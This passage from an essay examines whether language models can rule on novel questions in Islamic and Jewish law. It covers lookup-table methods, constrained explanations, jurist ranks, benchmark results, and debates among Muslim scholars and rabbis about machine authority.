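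Suppose an astronaut on the Moon has no water to spare and wants to perform dry ablution with Moon dust. The table needs no new concept, so the chapter stays closed. But to fill in two of the five columns, someone has to decide whether Moon dust is suitable and when a prayer time begins in a place where the sun rises about once a month. These decisions are the hard part of the question, and the procedure can't help with them. Once someone has made them, finding the ruling is trivial.

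Noticing that a concept is missing may be harder still. For example, if a table of intoxicants has no column for whether a person consumes the thing, the program will immediately forbid the headset that makes people drunk without their swallowing anything, and give no sign of the gap. A jurist who thinks consumption might matter would add the column, and would then have to decide how to rule on something that intoxicates but isn't food, drink or a drug.

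Islamic Law Blog's *The Book and AI, Part 2* (2025) reports that Muslim scholars object that computational models are backward-looking and so cannot resolve novel questions that require human judgement. The objection fairly describes the table, but it matters less if a person supplies the judgement first, as the closed-chapter method requires.

Abdelwahab reports no test of the procedure beyond working through dry ablution. His team had earlier built prototypes for ordinary and dry ablution, but reduced the tables to rules by hand. In *Theoretical Foundations*, he lists empirical validation as future work, starting with one small chapter such as dry ablution. The paper's sample rule suggests why such testing is needed. It allows dry ablution to someone who is sick *and* has no water, at the time of the afternoon prayer. In the 32-row table, lack of water is enough without sickness, at any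 prayer time, so a program with only the sample rule would give the wrong answer for a healthy traveller who has no water.

### Letting a language model fill in the columns

A language model could in principle read a question and fill in the columns, and the table would then give the ruling. In *Al-Ghasali*, the user instead sets the facts with buttons, a program looks up the ruling, and a general language model, GLM-4.6, only explains the result.

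To stop the model from inventing legal facts, Abdelwahab restricts it to approved words and phrases. The model can't write "however", because the word might undermine the ruling. The sample grammar for dry ablution allows only one sentence, which gives the ruling as valid because water is absent and dust is present, so a simple template could print it without a language model. The paper proves that the explanation can't contradict the table under these restrictions, provided the user chose the right inputs, but it gives no accuracy figures.

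*Theoretical Foundations* describes a prototype that comes closer to having a model do the classification. A user asks a question in ordinary Arabic, a language model proposes the relevant facts, the user confirms them, and fixed rules produce the ruling. Abdelwahab argues that the confirmation step prevents made-up facts from reaching the rules, but his description includes no test results.

Confirmation should work well for plain facts, since users know whether they have water, but it works badly for legal classification. The astronaut can't confirm that Moon dust is suitable, because that is what she wants to know. A mufti would have to confirm it, and would then be answering the novel part of the question.

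In inheritance cases, Gemini had more trouble identifying the heirs than assigning their shares, even though categories such as "son" and "wife" have settled meanings. This suggests that classification would be the weak point. Categories such as "excuse" and "suitable dust" leave much more room for disagreement.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination on novel questions. Researchers could give a model and several jurists of one school the same new cases and the same blank columns, allow them to answer that a concept is missing, and compare the answers column by column. If the jurists disagreed about Moon dust and the model filled in a confident "yes", the final ruling would look as certain as any other in the table. The model might have chosen "yes" only because earlier rulings allow dust and the question contains the same word. In that case, the table would make the ruling repeatable,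 but the model would have filled in the deciding column by retrieving precedent.

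## Whether a model's answer to a new question can count as a ruling

Suppose a mufti decides that Moon dust is suitable for dry ablution, and a language model reaches the same answer by the same argument. The mufti has issued a fatwa, but whether the model has also issued one depends partly on whether its reasoning is sound and partly on whether a machine has any authority to rule. Either can exist without the other, since a student can argue flawlessly without the authority to rule, and a qualified mufti can issue a fatwa that is badly argued.

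### The ranks of jurists

Muslim jurists rank one another by competence, and a jurist's authority depends on his rank. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026) use these ranks in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* to work out where a language model belongs. The most detailed list they use comes from the jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli (d. 2015).

| Rank | What the jurist does |
|---|---|
| Independent jurist | Establishes a school's method |
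| Bounded-independent jurist | Works within that method |
| Restricted jurist | Extends the school's logic to matters it has not addressed |
| Jurist of preference | Weighs conflicting views |
| Jurist of fatwa | Applies the school's rulings without drawing new analogies |
| Follower | Keeps to established positions |

Within an existing school of law, the restricted jurist is mainly responsible for answering new questions. A jurist of fatwa, even one who advises people every day, may be unqualified to answer them.

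Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, held that even a skilled legal theorist can't give fatwas without practical experience, because he may misunderstand what has happened or which circumstances matter. But he and Ibn al-Salah also allowed for muftis who are competent in only one area. By that standard, a model that divided estates reliably might be competent only in inheritance law.

Omran and colleagues compare models with four types of jurist. They judge that models partly imitate the theorist, who analyses and classifies the law, but fall short of the mufti, who has to weigh a person's circumstances and the purposes of the law. Models recall far more than the follower but still depend on other people's rulings. They fail as the fourth type, which combines the restricted jurist with the jurist of preference, because they list opinions without judging which is stronger.

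That failure concerns only the jurist of preference. Omran and colleagues don't separately assess whether a model can extend a school's logic to a new matter, so their ranking omits the task that matters most for novel questions. They write elsewhere, citing *IslamicLegalBench*, that models are weak at analogy and at finding the reason for a ruling. But Elmahjub and colleagues, who made that benchmark, conclude that the models mainly lack legal knowledge. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two of nine models by more than 1%, which they take as a sign that the models had seen little Islamic law in training. If they are right, better training data would remove much of the problem.

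Omran and colleagues also argue that models can't tell evidence that is certain (*qat'i*) from evidence that is only probable (*zanni*) unless a text states the difference. Jurists grade both how reliably a text was transmitted and how clear its meaning is. An explicit verse of the Quran settles a matter, while a report with a single chain of narrators leaves room for analogy or public interest. A model that confused the two might use analogy or public interest to set aside a text that settles the matter.

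Omran and colleagues ran no tests, but this claim would be easy to test by extending one of several existing benchmarks, such as *IslamicLegalBench*. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) treats these grades as a counterpart to the problem of matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. It proposes six categories of failure, each pairing a concept from Islamic law with a known type of machine-learning error. On that view, models grade evidence badly now but could learn to do better.

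### What a questioner can put into words

Omran and colleagues most emphasize what they call the "passive contextual element". A mufti considers the questioner's intention, local custom and the consequences of a ruling, often without anyone mentioning them. Omran and colleagues accept that a user could include this context in a prompt, but object that most users don't know which facts matter.

Of these, the questioner's intention is the easiest for a model to learn. Suppose a man tells his wife to go back to her family and later asks whether he has divorced her. Sunni jurists generally treat such an ambiguous phrase as a divorce if he meant it as one. A mufti has to ask the man what he meant, and a model could ask the same question. A mufti in the same room might notice that the man is lying, but one who answers by letter would not.

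Rulings that depend on custom are harder for a model. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki, told muftis not to cling to the rulings in their books when customs change. He said a mufti should ask a questioner from another region what people do there and rule accordingly, even against the custom of his own town. A model could also ask, but the questioner may describe the custom wrongly or selectively. For example, a man who has bought a house and wants to keep the seller's oven has a reason to say that ovens always come with the house, and a model may not know whether this is true, although a local mufti would.

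The questioner can describe how an act will affect him, but often not how it will affect others. Someone who wants to use the headset that makes people drunk can promise to wear it only at home. He can't say what will happen if thousands of people hear that it is lawful, which matters because jurists sometimes ban an act for what it leads to. A mufti can't be sure either, though he may have seen how people in his town responded to his last ruling. A developer could collect such information for a model, but it would not come from the questioner.

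Information in a prompt can also mislead a model. Elmahjub and colleagues found that six of the nine models they tested accepted misleading legal assumptions more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the problem slightly worse. If a user writes "since this headset is a medical device", the model may therefore accept that classification without examining it, even though it is the hardest part of the question.

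A good mufti would question the premise and may decide not to answer. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist, held that a scholar does not owe a layman a full answer if the question is speculative or beyond the layman's understanding. If no one had built the headset yet, a scholar could decline a question about it as speculative.

Most of this objection would no longer apply if models asked the right questions before answering. Jan's yoga study had no follow-up questions, so it could not show whether models ask them. A better test would give muftis and models the same question without background details and compare what they ask before they rule.

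### Ijtihad in Twelver Shi'i law

Latifi (2024) writes in *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi'i Ijtihad* that a Twelver jurist needs more than a dozen disciplines. The jurist begins with the Quran, using commentaries, dictionaries and grammar to decide whether a verse makes a law or only gives moral advice. He then investigates the people who handed down each report, and asks whether the events behind a text limit its meaning.

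If the Quran and the reports don't address a matter, the jurist turns to "valid conjectures". These are general rules drawn from what the Prophet and the Imams, his successors in Shi'i belief, said, did or tacitly approved. Jurists disagree about which conjectures are valid and when, so he also has to consult roughly 1,200 years of their opinions.

Much of this is searching and cross-checking, and software already helps with it. Programs can match reports that have the same meaning but different wording, and distinguish narrators who share a name. Latifi separates this assistance from a model that carries out ijtihad alone. He concludes that generative models are not yet suitable for ijtihad, because of problems such as invented sources, bias and unexplained answers, but that rapid progress may make them effective.

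Better models could resolve those complaints. But even after finding every earlier opinion, a jurist still has to decide which general rule covers a novel question.

### The Fiqh Academy and Dar al-Ifta

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, produced *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at a meeting in Doha that May. *Faith & Technology* quotes the resolution's default ruling that developing and using AI is permissible. This permission doesn't make an AI's answer a fatwa, because permission to use a tool, such as a telephone to reach a mufti, doesn't give the tool a mufti's authority.

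Although the council met to decide new questions, it started from the closest earlier decisions. Its resolution opens by listing the ones it had reviewed, including decisions on smart contracts and on praying behind an imam over the telephone, radio or television.

Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, called its tenth annual conference "The Making of the Competent Muftī in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that it wants to train people to work alongside the technology. In *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* (2026), Fazal studies this conference and the Doha meeting, and argues that contemporary jurists often treat a fatwa too narrowly, as a codified legal rule. Fazal sees a fatwa as a response to a real person at a particular time. The narrower view makes it easier to count a machine's answer as a fatwa, because a program can state a rule without knowing who asked.

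Older descriptions of the mufti suggest different answers. Al-Qarafi compared him to a translator who explains God's speech to people who don't understand it, and who are free to accept or reject his explanation. A machine could in principle translate faithfully. Other manuals call the mufti a signatory for God, and someone who signs a document is responsible for it. Greater accuracy would make a model a better translator, but it would not give the model a signatory's responsibility.

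Muftis had no scientific training, so they consulted biomedical scientists when ruling on organ transplants and cloning. Fazal reports that the scholar Mohammed Ghaly calls these scientists "co-muftis" because they began to influence the rulings as well as supply the facts. A model that only summarises the sources could likewise influence the rulings of a mufti who relies on its summaries.

### Cherlow's reservations and Abraham's replies

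In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, written a few months after ChatGPT came out, Rabbi Michael Abraham discusses a lecture in which another Israeli rabbi, Yuval Cherlow, raised three reservations about AI rulings. By Abraham's account, Cherlow assumed a system that rules as well as possible, so a better model would not by itself resolve his reservations.

Cherlow's institutional reservation is that halakha limits who may be a judge or posek, and software doesn't seem to fit any eligible category. Abraham replies that these limits apply only to bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court. In his view, people rely on a modern posek for his expertise and have no duty to obey him, so they could also rely on a machine that became equally expert. Abraham adds that a community's own rabbi does have formal authority, but only because the community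 gave it to him, and it could give the same authority to a cattle herder.

Cherlow also argued that a posek should rule differently for different people, which an algorithm might not be able to do. He gave the example of Moshe Feinstein, who ruled that a guide dog may enter a synagogue. Cherlow believes that Feinstein first saw that he had to permit it for human reasons and only then looked for legal arguments. If so, the reasons in a responsum don't always show how the rabbi reached his verdict. A model's stated reasons may mislead in the same way, so comparing written arguments tests how well each side justifies a ruling more than how it reached one.

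Abraham thinks a posek should lay out the options and the "price" of each and let the questioner choose, rather than tailor rulings. Omran and colleagues see this as a defect in assistants that retrieve sources, comparing them to a mufti who reports several sources and leaves the person to decide. A list of options would therefore meet Abraham's standard but not theirs, and greater accuracy wouldn't settle which of them is right about a jurist's job.

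Cherlow's last reservation is that people often bring a question to a rabbi because they want a relationship with him. Abraham calls this a very weak argument. He replies that those people should go to a rabbi, but that someone who asks an AI probably wants only the answer.

Abraham was more cautious about what models can do. He expected them to find plausible precedents and apply given principles, but to have difficulty with creative analogies. He thought they would eventually manage those too. To check, he suggested asking poskim to assess models' rulings on various cases, or giving models the exams for rabbinic ordination. He suspected they would do well in the exams, which as far as he could tell don't test original thinking.

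### Dicta's automatic posek

Abraham returned to the subject in *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, after Moshe Koppel, the founder of Dicta, sent him a link to Dicta's automatic posek. Abraham found the results "quite impressive" and admired the rabbinic Aramaic. But he doesn't describe any of the questions or answers, and Koppel is a friend, so Abraham's praise is weak evidence of how the system handles a new case.

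Elsewhere, Abraham distinguishes between *first-order* and *second-order* rulings. A posek makes a first-order ruling by working out the law from the Talmud and its commentaries, and a second-order ruling by choosing among existing opinions, using rules such as following the majority. Second-order ruling is respectable and a computer could do much of it, but a novel question has no existing opinions to choose from, so an automatic posek would have to make a first-order ruling. Abraham remarks that a system that relied only on sources and ignored the person would not necessarily be making second-order rulings.

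Abraham also qualifies his claim that circumstances are for the questioner to judge. A posek has to understand a situation even to present the options, and may be too far from it to do so. In the Kovno Ghetto during the Holocaust, Rabbi Gibraltar held that property law no longer applied, so there was no such thing as theft. A contemporary scholar criticised this, but Abraham thinks nobody who had not lived in such conditions could judge it.

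A language model has not lived in any conditions, which would seem to disqualify it from giving rulings. Abraham answers that a posek needs to understand a person's distress but doesn't need to feel it. Developers could train a model on many people's descriptions of their situations and the poskim's replies, and add video to capture body language. This might work for common kinds of distress, but it is least convincing for novel questions. The training requires earlier rulings for people in similar situations, and the rabbis of the ghetto had few or none to follow.

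Abraham proposes giving a model everything a posek sees and hears, training it on the resulting rulings, and then comparing its answers with those of human poskim. He argues that a significant gap would show that human empathy involves something beyond the senses. But a gap could also come from too little training data or a weak model. Poskim disagree with one another too, so researchers would first need to know how much two rabbis' answers differ.

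In another of his examples, Abraham holds that people in different countries can form a *minyan*, the quorum for communal prayer, on a video call, because an online site is now a real place to those who meet there. He expects that an older posek unfamiliar with such calls would reject this immediately. A reader objected that people on a call don't feel together, and that most social gatherings returned to being in person after the pandemic. GPT-5 presented a similar idea about virtual places to Brand as a new insight, but it may have been repeating an argument that rabbis had already made. It also has only other people's descriptions of what a video call is like, which is what Abraham and his reader disagree about.

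### If a model made no mistakes

Some rabbis would refuse a ruling even from a perfect model. Abraham quotes Yaakov Ariel, who holds that only human thought can decide halakha, however sophisticated a computer becomes. Ariel cites Menashe Klein's view that a Torah scroll checked by a person who made an error is preferable to one checked by a computer that made none. Abraham calls Klein's view absurd because the purpose of checking a scroll is to find errors.

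In *AI for Halacha* (August 2026), Daniel Mann, who answers questions for Eretz Hemdah, a rabbinic institute in Jerusalem, distinguishes halakhic information from *p'sak*, a ruling. Meir of Rothenburg's exception similarly separates passing on a ruling from making one. Mann would trust a future AI with established law, since people already take such questions to a knowledgeable acquaintance, but he holds that a new question, or a dilemma with conflicting factors, needs *p'sak* from a human scholar.

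Mann argues from two texts that a machine's answer doesn't become a ruling just by being correct. Deuteronomy 17:8–11 sends difficult cases to the priests and the judge of the day. In the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b), a heavenly voice supports one rabbi's opinion, but the other rabbis follow the majority against it, which Mann takes to show that human scholars can overrule heaven. Mann adds that God may help a devout person who struggles with a question, and that no benchmark could measure that help.

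Abraham could reply that both texts are about courts or assemblies of sages, whose formal authority he already accepts. The disagreement is then whether a rabbi who answers an email about a new device acts as a judge or as an expert. More accurate software would help Abraham's case only if the rabbi acts as an expert.

Better models would, however, fix the faults Mann finds in current ones. He writes that they invent sources and rely on one source even when most authorities disagree with it. They also miss part of a question and answer a similar case instead, which is a failure to retrieve the right precedent. In a quick trial, Mann asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but they differed on those that rabbis dispute.

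Another of Abraham's readers argued that a posek must himself be bound by the commandments. This requirement would exclude a learned non-Jew as well as a machine, however well they ruled. Abraham accepts the comparison and says he would rely on a non-Jew who knew the law and whom he trusted.

Accountability is a similar problem in Islamic law. Omran and colleagues stress that a jurist takes responsibility towards the person who asks. Fazal describes a South Asian mufti who first ruled that a loudspeaker invalidated prayer and later allowed its use while discouraging it. His followers knew whose judgement had changed. When a company updates a model, the answer to the same question may change without any jurist having reconsidered it. The company could publish the changes and have a named mufti approve them, but the mufti would then be responsible for them.

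Latifi reports that some Shi'i scholars who favour using AI also fear that students will lose touch with the sources and become worse at deriving rulings. This concern would grow as models became more reliable, because students would have less reason to practise. Yet a mufti who has to approve a model's answer to a new question needs to be able to derive rulings, because he can't check the answer against an existing one.

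People may also treat a model as an authority without asking whether it is one. El Ganadi notes in *The Illusion of Knowledge* that, as of March 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Fanar typically carried disclaimers. El Ganadi also cites research which found that longer, more fluent explanations increase users' confidence even when they are no more accurate. Because a fatwa isn't binding, its practical effect depends on whether the person who asked trusts it enough to act on it. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer has therefore used it as a ruling, even if no jurist would call it one.
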